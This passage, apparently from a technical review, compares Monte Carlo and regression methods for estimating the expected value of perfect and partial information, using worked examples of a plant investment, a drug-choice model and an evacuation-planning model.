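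Neither form was reliably better in their tests. In one test, an engineer decides whether to reinforce a clay slope after measuring its strength at one depth. When reinforcement cost 200,000, estimates from samples of 100 readings had a standard deviation of 19,634 for the form that uses the gains and 9,118 for the form that subtracts the known mean. When it cost 900,000, the standard deviations were 1,028 and 26,392. The split-sample combination had the lowest standard deviation of the three in both cases, at 4,764 and 919.

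### When the decision rarely changes

Plain sampling becomes inefficient when the baseline option is almost always right. Suppose the plant's expected payoff were £10 million instead of £1 million, with the same standard deviation of £5 million. Building would be wrong in only 2.3% of cases. In a sample of 1,000 draws, about 977 would have a gain of zero, and the estimate would depend on the other 23. Total EVPI would be £42,000, and the estimate would have a standard error of £12,000. Reducing that error to 5% of the EVPI, which 1,000 draws achieve for the original plant, would take about 32,000 draws.

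Stratified sampling spreads the draws more evenly. Friedli and colleagues test a version called Latin hypercube sampling, in which the computer divides each input's distribution into N equally likely intervals, takes one value from each interval and pairs the values of different inputs at random. The sample can no longer contain too many high values of X or of Y, but it can still combine them in unrepresentative ways. For the original plant, this method reduces the standard error at 1,000 draws to about 0.034, whichever of the two forms the analyst uses. Friedli and colleagues found that it helped most with few inputs and did little better than plain sampling when they split one uncertain quantity into five.

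Importance sampling draws more often from the region where the decision changes. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies each gain by the draw's density under the true distribution divided by its density under the sampling distribution. In the £10 million case, drawing V from a normal distribution with mean −2 instead of 10 reduces the standard error from £12,000 to £1,300. Plain sampling would need about 80 times as many draws to achieve the same reduction.

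The ideal sampling density is proportional to the true density times the gain. Every weighted gain then equals total EVPI, so one draw is enough. But scaling this density to integrate to 1 requires dividing by total EVPI, which is what the analyst is trying to calculate. Friedli and colleagues therefore approximate the ideal density by using some of their draws to fit a Gaussian process, a flexible regression surface, to the probability of failure.

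One test of importance sampling used a structure that fails if its load exceeds its resistance. Failure costs 1,000,000, and an action that prevents it costs 250,000. The resistance is the sum of five uncertain components, and the engineer can measure it with a small error before deciding. Over 250 repetitions with 100 draws each, Latin hypercube sampling had a root-mean-square error of 398. Importance sampling reduced it to 122, even though half of the 100 draws were used to fit the surface.

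The probability of failure before measurement is 0.7%, and the action is worthwhile only if the measurement raises it above 25%. With the study's distributions, that happens about once in 700 measurements, so in most plain samples of 100 the decision never changes. An error of 122 is a large improvement on 398, but it is nearly as large as the value of the measurement, which is about 130 at this action cost. An estimate with that error would be accurate enough to reject a survey costing 5,000, but not to decide on one costing 100.

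### Uncertainty that nobody can resolve

The one-loop procedure calculates the value of knowing everything that varies between draws, including events that no research could predict. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three systems, similar to flood protection, of increasing strength and cost. The owner is uncertain about each system's strength, the cost of failure and the typical size of the loads. The largest load that will occur is also uncertain, but that is a matter of chance.

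If the draws include the largest load, total EVPI is €2.3 million. An owner who knew that load could buy the cheapest system able to withstand it. If the analyst averages over the load first and then takes the maximum across the options, the value of learning everything else is €0.92 million. Straub and colleagues recommend reporting the smaller figure, because research can reduce only the other uncertainties.

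They could average over the load with an integral for each draw. In a model without such an integral, the analyst has to simulate many loads for each set of the other inputs, using a second loop inside the first.

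## Computing the value of learning one input with two nested loops

For partial EVPI, the second loop does the averaging that a sample with one draw per branch cannot do. An outer loop draws a value of the input of interest, and an inner loop draws the inputs that would still be uncertain once that value was known. This is nested Monte Carlo, which Brennan and colleagues set out as a general procedure for any payoff function. To value knowledge of X with K outer draws and J inner draws, the analyst takes these steps:

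1. Draw a value of X.
2. Hold X at that value and draw J sets of the remaining inputs from their distribution given X.
3. Average each option's payoff over the J sets and record the highest average.
4. Do this K times, average the recorded values, and subtract the expected payoff of the baseline option.

In symbols, with x_k for the outer draws and y_jk for the inner ones,

partial EVPI of X ≈ (1/K) Σ_k max_d [ (1/J) Σ_j V(d, x_k, y_jk) ] − max_d E[ V(d, θ) ]

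At X = −3.9, the attempted rollback had the firm build because its single draw of Y happened to be favorable. With 100 draws of Y, the average payoff would be close to −2.9, with a standard error of 0.4, and the firm would stay out.

Step 2 uses the conditional distribution because learning X may also reveal something about Y. If X and Y are independent, the analyst can draw Y from its ordinary distribution. Otherwise, the conditional distribution may be hard to sample from, as Strong and Oakley warn. Goda (2018), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, suggests that such cases might need Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution whose density is known only up to a constant factor.

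### Why too few inner draws make information look too valuable

For a given x, let m_d be the true conditional expected payoff of option d, and let M_d be its average over J inner draws. Each M_d is an unbiased estimate of m_d. But the largest of the M_d is at least as large as any one of them, so its expected value is at least m_d for every option, including the best. Hence

E[ max_d M_d ] ≥ max_d m_d

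This upward bias also affects the baseline term in total EVPI, but here it arises at every outer draw, so the errors do not cancel.

For the plant, the bias can be calculated exactly. The average payoff from building over J inner draws is 1 + X plus the average of J values of Y. That average has variance 16/J, so the average payoff is normal with mean 1 and variance s² = 9 + 16/J. If the analyst knows that the baseline option is worth exactly 1, the estimate has mean sL(1/s).

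| Inner draws, J | s | Average estimate (£ million) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.534 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.860 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 0.773 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Exact inner average | 3.00 | 0.763 | 0 |

With J = 1, the procedure is the same as the failed rollback and estimates total EVPI. The formula does not include K, the number of outer draws, so increasing K makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

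When J, the number of inner draws, is more than a few, the bias is about £1 million divided by J. Almost all of it comes from values of X near the switching point of −1. With J = 100, the average payoff from building at that point is zero give or take 0.4, and taking the larger of that average and zero adds 0.16. At X = 0 the same step adds less than £1,000, because building is better there and the average of 100 draws is nearly always positive. Quadrupling J halves both the error at the switching point and the range of X over which the firm might choose wrongly, so the bias falls to a quarter.

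If the analyst also has to estimate the baseline term, the bias in that estimate shifts the result in the opposite direction. Brennan and colleagues designed the first of their three case studies to measure both biases. Its two treatments have payoffs of 20,000 and 19,500 times two independent normal inputs, respectively, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the biases have exact formulas. With 100 inner draws and a million draws for the baseline term, the estimate for the first input was 0.49% too high on average. With only 1,000 draws for the baseline term, it was 1.55% too low. The baseline term needs no inner loop, so using a large sample for it takes little computation.

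### Dividing the draws between the loops

The second case study is a choice between two drugs with 19 uncertain inputs, all normally distributed, including response rates, side effects, days in hospital and how long patients respond. Brennan and colleagues value a year of healthy life at £10,000 and report each partial EVPI on a scale where total EVPI is 100. To see how many draws they needed, they made all the inputs independent and estimated the partial EVPI for the two response rates together. The estimate was 44 with ten draws in each loop and 25 with 1,000 outer and 10,000 inner draws.

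Increasing only the number of outer draws did little to correct the estimate of 44. With ten inner draws and 1,000 outer draws, the estimate was still 36. The two drugs' expected payoffs differ by about £345, but the payoffs have standard deviations of £2,510 and £2,864. An average of ten inner draws therefore has a standard error of £800 or £900, and the simulated decision maker often picks the worse drug because its average happens to be higher.

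With 100 outer and 500 inner draws the estimate was 27, and every larger combination gave between 23 and 30. Brennan and colleagues concluded that these numbers of draws usually get the order of magnitude right, though some models may need more. With 100 inner and 1,000 outer draws, however, the estimate was 15, far below 25, even though a small inner sample biases the estimate upwards. This is probably because they reused the same inner draws at every outer value. The outer values would then share the errors in the inner averages, and more outer draws would not average them out. For the plant with J = 100, reuse would leave an error with a standard deviation of about £250,000 however large K was.

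The third case study makes the model less linear, using five versions and four groups of inputs. In repeated runs, raising the outer draws from 100 to 300 reduced the standard deviation of the estimates by 38%, close to the 42% expected from the square-root rule. Raising the inner draws from 100 to 500 reduced it by only 11%. Based on these experiments, Brennan and colleagues recommended fewer outer draws and more inner ones.

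Goda reached the opposite conclusion from theory. The bias depends on J and the random error mostly on K, so the best split of a fixed budget balances the two. If the bias is proportional to 1/J, the best number of outer draws grows as the two-thirds power of the budget and the number of inner draws as the one-third power. The plant supports Goda. Here are four ways to spend 50,000 evaluations of the payoff from building, with fresh inner draws each time and the baseline mean known:

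| Outer draws, K | Inner draws, J | Bias (£ million) | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.208 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.094 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.097 | 0.032 | 0.10 |

The split of 100 and 500 almost eliminates the bias, but its total error is more than three times that of the best row. (Using draw-by-draw differences from the baseline option would cut the standard errors by about a third.) Brennan and colleagues' own figures fit this pattern, since tripling the outer draws reduced random error more than multiplying the inner draws by five did. The split may matter less in other problems. Goda found similar results from three splits on a problem with five normal inputs.

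Finding suitable values of K and J by trial and error takes too long with a slow model. In *Simulation sample sizes for Monte Carlo partial EVPI calculations*, Oakley, Brennan and colleagues (2010) offer an algorithm that uses a pilot of about 600 model runs to estimate the bias and helps the analyst choose K and J. Brennan and colleagues also suggest using a small inner sample to find the best option at each outer value, and adding more inner draws only if that option differs from the baseline option.

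### Why nesting converges slowly

Halving the error in nested Monte Carlo takes eight times as many evaluations, because halving the random error takes four times as many outer draws and halving the bias takes twice as many inner draws for each outer draw. Ordinary Monte Carlo needs only four times as many draws. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations with nested Monte Carlo, instead of 1/ε².

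For the plant, estimating the value of learning X with an error of £10,000 takes about 11 million evaluations, even with the best split between the inner and outer loops. A single loop estimates total EVPI to the same accuracy with 106,000.

The amount of computation can grow faster than that. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) gives a bound on the mean squared error of order 1/K + 1/J. The bound requires little more than a limit on the slope of the function applied to the inner average, and the maximum meets this condition. Judging by this bound alone, the best split has K proportional to J, and halving the root mean squared error takes sixteen times the computation. The error falls faster in the plant example because the firm is rarely close to indifferent. The chance that X lies within a small distance of −1 is proportional to that distance. If two options had equal expected payoffs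 over a whole range of X, sampling noise would determine which one looked better throughout that range, and the bias would fall only as 1/√J.

### Setting the other inputs to their means

The inner loop is unnecessary if the analyst can calculate the conditional expected payoff directly. In 1998 Felli and Hazen proposed a shortcut that draws the input of interest in a single loop and holds every other input at its mean. For the plant, this sets Y to 0, so the payoff from building becomes 1 + X, which is exactly the conditional expected payoff. The estimate converges to 0.763 at the ordinary rate with one evaluation per draw.

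Brennan and colleagues give two sets of conditions, either of which makes the shortcut exact:

- Every option's payoff is a sum of products of different inputs, and all the inputs are independent.
- Every option's payoff is linear in the remaining inputs, and those inputs are independent of the inputs of interest. They may be correlated with each other, and their coefficients may depend on the inputs of interest.

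The first condition is sufficient because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Many simple decision trees satisfy it, since they multiply probabilities by costs or benefits and add up the results. In the drug model with independent inputs, the shortcut and the nested procedure differed by at most 3% of total EVPI. The nested estimates were slightly higher, which is consistent with their upward bias.

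The shortcut of setting Y to its mean fails when the payoff is curved in Y. Suppose building the plant paid X − 1 + Y²/8. Since Y² averages 16, the conditional expected payoff is still 1 + X and the value of learning X is still 0.763. But setting Y to its mean of 0 makes the payoff X − 1, which is 2 too low at every X. The average of the larger of X − 1 and 0 is 0.763, and subtracting the true baseline value of 1 gives −0.237. The value of information cannot be negative, so the analyst would at least notice this error.

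In their third case study, Brennan and colleagues replaced the fixed length of response with a Markov model, in which patients move each period between responding, not responding and death, with uncertain probabilities. The payoff then contains powers of those probabilities, and its curvature increases with the number of periods. They ran the model with 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 periods. The shortcut gave negative estimates of the value of learning the response rates with 10, 15 and 20 periods. It worked well for the transition probabilities, because the payoff is linear in the other inputs once those probabilities are known.

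A good linear fit is not enough to justify the shortcut. In one version, a linear regression explained 97% of the variation in payoffs, yet the shortcut gave 19 for the value of learning the response rates, while the nested procedure gave 30.

### Correlated inputs

The shortcut also fails when the input of interest carries information about the others. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because the same economic conditions affect demand and cost. Given X, Y is normal with mean (4ρ/3)X and variance 16(1 − ρ²). The conditional expected payoff is therefore

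E[V | X] = 1 + (1 + 4ρ/3)X

With ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the expected payoff given X is 5 instead of 3, so the value of learning X rises from 0.763 to 1.534. This happens to equal the total EVPI of the original plant, but the correlation also raises total EVPI, to 1.96. The shortcut keeps Y at 0 for every X, so its result does not change.

| Correlation between X and Y | True value of learning X (£ million) | Shortcut |
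|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.534 | 0.763 |
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| −0.5 | 0.083 | 0.763 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0.763 |

At a correlation of −0.75, worse costs fully offset better demand on average, so learning X does not help the firm decide whether to build. Two nested loops give the same wrong answers as the shortcut if the inner loop draws Y from its unconditional distribution instead of its distribution given X.

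Brennan and colleagues tested correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in the drug model. They correlated the response rates with the lengths of response, and the two drugs' effects on quality of life with each other. At 0.1, the value of learning both quality-of-life effects was 52 by the shortcut and 58 by the nested procedure. At 0.6, the difference was 18 points for those inputs and 36 points for the two response rates. The shortcut's estimates were always too low in these tests, although Brennan and colleagues cite an earlier case study where the shortcut's estimate was too high.

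For the plant, the shortcut would be correct if it replaced Y with its conditional mean instead of its overall mean. In the drug model, that would not work for any of the groups of inputs tested, because the model multiplies remaining inputs that are correlated with each other, so the mean of their product is not the product of their means.

Brennan and colleagues suggest using the shortcut with about 100 draws to screen out unimportant inputs in large models. In their case studies, inputs that did not affect the decision had values near zero by both methods. But this screening is risky when inputs are correlated. Suppose a rival's sales have no effect on the plant's profit but have a correlation of 0.8 with X. The shortcut gives them a value of exactly zero because they do not appear in the payoff, although learning them would be worth £540,000.

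### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Ordinary nesting uses the full inner sample at every outer draw, even when a few inner draws would identify the best option. Giles and Goda (2017), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, reduce this waste with multilevel Monte Carlo. They start from an estimate with one inner draw per outer draw and add a series of corrections, each estimating the effect of doubling the number of inner draws.

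With one inner draw, the estimate for the plant averages 1.534, which is the total EVPI. Doubling the inner draws to two lowers the average by 0.341, doubling to four lowers it by another 0.200, and doubling to eight by another 0.111. Each further doubling lowers it by roughly half as much as the one before, and all the reductions, including the first three, add up to 0.771, the difference between total and partial EVPI.

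To estimate a correction, the analyst draws one value of X, makes an even number of inner draws, and splits them in half. The correction is the mean of the two halves' highest average payoffs minus the highest average payoff for the full set. Suppose X = −0.6 and building averages 1.2 over one pair of inner draws and −0.4 over the other. The firm would build on the first pair and stay out on the second, for payoffs of 1.2 and 0, which average 0.6. Over all four draws, building averages 0.4, so the correction is 0.2. At X = 5, the two pairs might average 7.1 and 4.9. The firm would build on either pair, so the average over the halves and the payoff for the full set are both 6.0, and the correction is zero.

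With many inner draws, the correction is zero unless X lies very close to the switching point. Giles and Goda show that with 2^ℓ inner draws, the chance of a non-zero correction and its typical size both shrink as 2^(−ℓ/2). The variance of the correction therefore shrinks as 2^(−3ℓ/2), while the computation per outer draw grows only as 2^ℓ. Corrections with many inner draws need so few outer draws that most of the computation goes into corrections with few inner draws, and the total is again of order 1/ε², as in ordinary Monte Carlo.

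This result needs two conditions. The probability that the input of interest falls within a given distance of a switching point must shrink in proportion to that distance, and the gap between the best two options must grow at least linearly with distance from the switching point. Without these conditions, Giles and Goda still prove that the computation required is of order (log ε)²/ε², which is only slightly worse.

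They tested the method on Brennan and colleagues' drug model, with correlations of 0.6 between the response rates and lengths of response. Learning the two response rates was worth £248, learning the two lengths of response £538, and learning the response rates and the quality-of-life effects together £841, out of a total EVPI of £1,047. To reach an error of £1, multilevel sampling needed 22 to 41 million evaluations, and ordinary nesting needed about ten times as many. To reach an error of 10p for the response rates, ordinary nesting needed more than a hundred times as many evaluations as multilevel sampling.

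Few decisions need a value of information to the nearest pound. The computational saving grows in proportion to the accuracy required, and if the same pattern held at lower accuracy, the two methods would need about the same amount of computation for an error of £10, or 1% of total EVPI. Multilevel sampling may therefore be useful mainly for problems where simpler methods fail. In *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point to problems with many inputs of interest and highly correlated estimates, where they consider it impractical to replace the inner loop with regression methods.

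Multilevel sampling still has a small bias because the analyst must stop adding corrections at some level. Goda removes this bias by choosing the level at random. Each outer draw estimates a single correction, which the analyst divides by the probability of choosing that level. This gives the rarely chosen high levels more weight, so the estimate equals, on average, the sum of the infinite series.

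Goda tested this on a choice with the same structure as the plant, with five independent normal inputs instead of two and a zero-payoff alternative. Over 100 repetitions at each budget, the randomised estimates of partial EVPI became more accurate than nested ones as the budget grew. For total EVPI, the ordinary single loop was better. One version of the method occasionally produced very large outliers. The probabilities Goda used fall by a factor of 2^(3/2) with each level, exactly as fast as the variance of the corrections in Giles and Goda's later analysis. That makes the variance of the estimate infinite, which probably explains the outliers. Probabilities that fell by a factor of 2^(5/4) would keep both the variance and the average amount of computation finite.

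A quantum computer could in theory reduce the computation further. Blanchet, Hamoudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-linear Quantum Monte Carlo* that it could estimate nested expectations of this kind to within an error of ε using on the order of 1/ε operations, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Kernel quadrature

All these methods give equal weight to every draw within a sample, even when two draws are almost identical and the second adds little. Kernel quadrature gives the draws different weights, chosen on the assumption that the payoff changes smoothly with the inputs. *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (Chen, Naslidnyk and Briol, 2025) applies it in both loops. For each outer value, the method takes a weighted average of each option's inner payoffs and keeps the highest average. It then takes a weighted average of these highest averages over the outer values.

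In Chen and colleagues' theory, the computation needed depends on the smoothness of the functions and the number of inputs, and can be well below 1/ε² when the functions are smooth and the inputs are few. But the theory requires the function applied between the two averages to be smooth, and a maximum has a kink where the best option changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that value-of-information problems break this condition, and use a rougher kernel for the outer average to allow for it.

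The method still worked well in their tests. For the lengths of response in the drug model, it had a lower average error over 100 repetitions than either nested or multilevel sampling, at every amount of computation they tried. They measured error against Giles and Goda's figure of £538. That figure is the difference between two Monte Carlo estimates, £1,047 and £509, and may be out by a pound or two, so it is too imprecise to rank methods whose errors are that small. A second test, which has an exact answer, values a financial risk as the average of the larger of a conditional expected loss and zero, the same form as the plant problem. In that test, the computation needed grew as the power 1.90 of the accuracy required, compared with 2.97 for nested sampling.

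These comparisons count payoff evaluations but leave out the work of calculating the weights, which in the worst case grows as the cube of the sample size. That work is negligible when each model run takes a minute, but it matters when the model is a one-line formula. The advantage over nested sampling also shrank as the number of inputs grew in an artificial test.

### Percentiles in the outer loop

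To value a single input, the analyst can use fixed values in the outer loop instead of random draws. One way is to divide the distribution of X into 20 equally likely slices, take the median of each (the 2.5th percentile, the 7.5th and so on up to the 97.5th), and run an inner sample at each of the 20 values. Brennan and colleagues estimate that for one input, this kind of numerical integration can replace about 1,000 random outer values with ten or fewer. Henrion, whose method for Analytica also uses 10 to 20 values, considers 100 to 1,000 inner draws usually more than enough.

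For the plant, with exact inner averages, the estimated value of learning X is 0.722 with ten percentiles and 0.744 with 20, while the true value is 0.763. The estimates are slightly low because each percentile represents a whole slice of X's distribution, which loses some of the variation that makes information valuable in the slice containing the switching point and the two end slices. An analyst would need about 12,000 random outer draws to get a standard error as small as the error from 20 percentiles.

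The inner averages still contain random error. With 1,000 fresh inner draws at each of the 20 percentiles, or 20,000 evaluations, the total error is about £30,000. With random outer draws, the best split of the same number of evaluations has an error of more than £80,000. Henrion also recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which would remove nearly all the inner error for the plant, because 1,000 evenly spread values of Y average almost exactly zero.

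Evenly spaced percentiles can miss a change of decision that occurs only in the tail. If the plant's expected payoff were £7 million, the firm would change its decision only when X was more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. The lowest of the 20 percentiles is 1.96 standard deviations below, so the estimated value of learning X would be zero, while the true value is £10,000. For problems with rare but serious outcomes, Henrion suggests importance sampling. Percentiles also require much more computation for groups of inputs, since 20 values each for three inputs make 8,000 combinations, and each needs its own inner sample.

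## Replacing the inner loop by regression on a single sample

Nested Monte Carlo estimates the conditional expected payoff from scratch at every outer value of X. It doesn't reuse the inner draws made at X = 1.9 when it estimates the expected payoff at X = 2.0, although the two values should be almost the same because the conditional expected payoff is usually a smooth function of X. An analyst can instead estimate the whole function at once by regressing the payoff on X across one ordinary sample, with no inner loop and no further model runs.

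Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, split the payoff of option d in draw n into two parts:

V(d, θ_n) = g_d(x_n) + e_n

Here g_d(x) is the conditional expected payoff E[V(d, θ) | X = x], and e_n is the remainder, which averages zero at every x because g_d(x) is the average payoff there. So each payoff in the sample is a noisy observation of g_d, and the noise comes from what the decision maker would still not know after learning X. For the decision to build the plant, g(x) is 1 + x and the noise is Y.

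The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw one sample of all the inputs and calculate each option's payoff in every draw.
2. Regress each option's payoff on the input of interest.
3. Replace the payoffs with the fitted values ĝ_d(x_n).
4. Average the highest fitted value in each draw, and subtract the highest average fitted value of any single option.

partial EVPI of X ≈ (1/N) Σ_n max_d ĝ_d(x_n) − max_d (1/N) Σ_n ĝ_d(x_n)

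This is the one-loop formula for total EVPI with fitted values in place of payoffs. The file *evppi npreg* in the voi package computes it in one line. The regression has already averaged over Y, so the maximum comes after the inner average, as it should.

The six draws that defeated rollback show the difference. A least-squares line through them is 1 + 0.55X.

| X | Payoff from building, V | Fitted value | Larger of fitted value and 0 |
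|---|---|---|---|
| −3.9 | 2.3 | −1.13 | 0 |
| −2.2 | −4.8 | −0.20 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 2.2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| +0.8 | −2.7 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| +1.9 | 5.5 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| +4.1 | 3.5 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| **Average** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.22 |

At X = −3.9 the firm now stays out, although building pays 2.3 in that draw, and at X = +0.8 it builds and loses money. The estimated value of learning X is 0.22, whereas the true line would give 0.68 on these draws, because six draws are too few to estimate the true slope of 1 accurately with so much noise. With 1,000 draws, the slope has a standard error of 0.04, and the estimated value of learning X averages 0.764 with a standard error of 0.08, compared with the exact value of 0.763.

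Regression needs about 64,000 draws to reduce the error to £10,000, while nested sampling needed about 11 million evaluations. This example slightly favours regression because a straight line is the right shape here. But the same draws can be reused for Y, or for any group of inputs in a larger model, whereas nested sampling needs new model runs for each.

### Chávez and Henrion's linear method

Chávez and Henrion had already developed a regression-based method in 1994. It fits a linear function of all the inputs at once and uses a formula for the last step instead of averaging over draws.

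The analyst first picks the two options with the highest average payoffs and defines z as the payoff of the better one minus that of the runner-up. A linear regression of each option's payoff on all the inputs then gives two sets of coefficients. Let b_i be the difference between the two coefficients on input i, so that z changes by b_i when the input rises by one unit. If the inputs are independent and input i has variance σ_i²,

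Var(z) = Σ_i b_i² σ_i²

Learning input k removes its term, b_k²σ_k², from the sum. The variance removed is also the variance of the thing that matters for the decision, the expected value of z once k is known:

Var( E[z | x_k] ) = Var(z) − E[ Var(z | x_k) ] = b_k² σ_k²

The mean of E[z | x_k] is simply the mean of z, written μ. If E[z | x_k] is also normal, its whole distribution is now known, and the value of learning k is the average loss it would allow the decision maker to avoid:

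partial EVPI of k = ∫ |m| p(m) dm, taken over m from −∞ to 0

Chávez and Henrion integrate this numerically, but the unit normal loss formula applies again and gives sL(μ/s), with s = |b_k|σ_k. For a group of inputs, s² is the sum of the variances removed.

For the plant, z is V and both coefficients are 1. Learning X removes a variance of 9, learning Y removes 16 and learning both removes 25, which gives the exact values of 0.763, 1.145 and 1.534. Three draws would be enough, because a regression on X and Y together has no residual noise.

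The method also covers imperfect information. Chávez and Henrion describe a source of information by its "relative information multiple" r, the variance of the input before the information divided by its variance afterwards. The source removes (r − 1)/r of the variance that perfect information would remove. A market survey that halved the variance of X would have r = 2 and be worth £0.44 million to the firm, more than half the value of knowing X exactly.

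The method requires payoffs that are roughly linear in the inputs. It also requires normal inputs; otherwise, the analyst has to treat z as normal knowing that it is not. Chávez and Henrion assume independence only to keep the presentation simple, but the formula above depends on it. If X and Y had a correlation of 0.5, the formula would give 0.763 for X, the same wrong value as the shortcut in the last section. Regressing on X alone gives a slope of 5/3 and the correct value, 1.534. The method also compares only two options, although Chávez extended it to more in a separate memorandum.

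Linearity is the assumption most likely to fail. With the curved payoff from the last section, X − 1 + Y²/8, the linear method correctly values learning X at £0.763 million, whereas setting Y to its mean gave a negative number. But high and low values of Y raise the payoff equally, so the coefficient on Y is zero and the method estimates that learning Y is worth nothing. Learning Y is actually worth £0.36 million, because the firm would stay out whenever Y was close to zero.

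Chávez and Henrion applied the method to a model for planning the evacuation of American civilians from a country in crisis. A planner chooses among three security forces, three sets of safe havens and three transport schedules, which makes 27 courses of action. Nine of the model's more than 100 inputs are uncertain: the number of citizens, the risk to them and the speed at which they reach the assembly areas, each for the capital, the north and the south. The payoffs are in lives. Knowing the number of citizens in the capital was worth about six lives, and knowing how fast they could move was worth more than seven. Computing all nine values took 1 minute 53 seconds on a Macintosh IIfx.

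The accuracy of those figures is unknown, since Chávez and Henrion left the comparison with exact answers for later work. The model simulates the flow of people over time, with risks that rise and fall as security forces arrive, so there is no particular reason to expect a linear payoff. The calculation also ignores any gain from switching to one of the 25 courses outside the top two.

### Splines and Gaussian processes

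Strong and colleagues use two kinds of flexible regression, which let the sample determine the shape of g instead of assuming a straight line. One is the generalised additive model, which adds together a smooth curve for each input of interest. Each curve is usually a cubic spline, made of short cubic pieces joined smoothly, and the fitting procedure penalises curves that wiggle too much.

Adding separate curves for each input misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. A spline surface can include interactions, but the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With four basis functions for each input, two inputs need 16 coefficients, four need 256 and seven need 16,384, which is more than the number of draws in many samples. Strong and colleagues expect the method to fail beyond about six interacting inputs.

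Their alternative for larger groups is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown values of g at all the draws as jointly normal, with a correlation between any two draws x and x′ of

exp[ −Σ_j ((x_j − x′_j)/δ_j)² ]

Draws with similar inputs therefore have similar values of g. The lengths δ_j control how quickly the similarity fades along each input, and the analyst estimates the lengths and the amount of noise from the sample. Neither the inputs nor the payoffs have to be normally distributed. However, the method inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every draw, so doubling the sample takes eight times the work.

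Strong and colleagues tested both regressions on Brennan and colleagues' drug model with correlated inputs, and on a version that follows patients through 20 periods of a Markov model. Each method used 10,000 model runs. The reference values come from much larger calculations, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Inputs learned | Reference (£) | Splines | Gaussian process | Nested, 1,000 outer × 10 inner |
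|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Drug model* | | | | |
| Response rates | 248 | 235 (16) | 234 (17) | 352 (25) |
| Response rates and quality-of-life effects | 841 | 832 (10) | 830 (11) | 909 (48) |
| Lengths of response | 536 | 541 (15) | 541 (16) | 583 (32) |
| *Markov version* | | | | |
| Response rates | 68 | 63 (10) | 62 (10) | 228 (15) |
| Response rates and quality-of-life effects | 587 | 582 (8) | 582 (9) | 624 (31) |
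| Transition probabilities | 417 | 410 (10) | 408 (10) | 468 (26) |

The two regressions used the same draws, and their estimates never differed by more than £2, so most of their error comes from the sample rather than the choice of regression. Splitting the nested runs into 100 outer and 100 inner draws reduced the bias but gave standard errors of £22 to £144. Nested sampling needed about 10 million runs to match the regressions. Those runs took 34 seconds for the drug model and 1.8 hours for the Markov version. For either model, the splines took about one second and the Gaussian process about three minutes.

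The reference value for the lengths of response is £536.28, with a standard error of £0.31. Chen and colleagues tested kernel quadrature against a value of £538, which was probably nearly £2 too high.

Regression is especially useful for models that simulate individual patients, because each payoff is itself an average over random patient histories. With 1,000 draws in each loop and 10,000 patients per draw, nested loops would require ten billion simulated patients. A regression can use the sample the analyst already has. Averaging over too few patients adds noise to the payoffs, but the regression smooths it out before the maximum is taken, so the noise does not push the estimate up. The same reasoning applies to Straub and colleagues' problem of chance events that no research can predict. Instead of simulating many loads for each set of the other inputs, an analyst could simulate one load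 per set and let the regression average over the loads.

### Sorting draws into bins

The simplest flexible regression is a step function. Strong and Oakley fit one by sorting the draws into bins and averaging within each. Every draw in a bin gets the same fitted value, and the analyst can roll the bin back like a branch of a decision tree.

The number of bins decides the result. These are the average estimates of the value of learning X from 1,000 draws of the plant:

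| Bins | Draws in each | Average estimate (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.53 |

Two bins recover most of the value, because the firm's choice changes only once and the boundary between the bins, at X = 0, is not far from the switching point of −1. Anything from five to 20 bins is good enough, since a single estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 anyway. Strong and Oakley show that this random error depends on the total number of draws and not on how the analyst divides them, so the analyst need only consider bias when choosing the bins. They recommend the smallest bins that keep the estimated upward bias below a set limit. To estimate the bias, they add random errors of the right size to the bin averages and measure how much the average maximum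 rises.

Binning needs no conditional distributions. In a version of the drug model where nested sampling required Markov chain Monte Carlo, binning was about 800 times faster with the same number of model evaluations. But it works poorly for groups of inputs. If one input needs 1,000 bins of 1,000 draws each, two inputs at the same resolution need a million bins and a billion draws.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues proposed in 2013 to put the cuts only where the decision changes. *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2017) explains how to find these cuts from a running total of payoff differences. For the six sorted draws, the running total of the payoff from building is 2.3, −2.5, −0.3, −3.0, 2.5 and 6.0. It is lowest after the fourth draw, so with the best single cut the firm stays out on the first four draws and builds on the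 last two. Staying out avoids a combined loss of 3.0, or 0.5 for each of the six draws. In a large sample, the lowest point is at X = −1, and its depth divided by the number of draws is the partial EVPI, 0.763.

This works well if the analyst knows how many times the decision changes. If it never changes, the running total can still dip by chance, and an analyst who cuts there assigns a positive value to worthless information.

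### How the methods compare and what analysts use now

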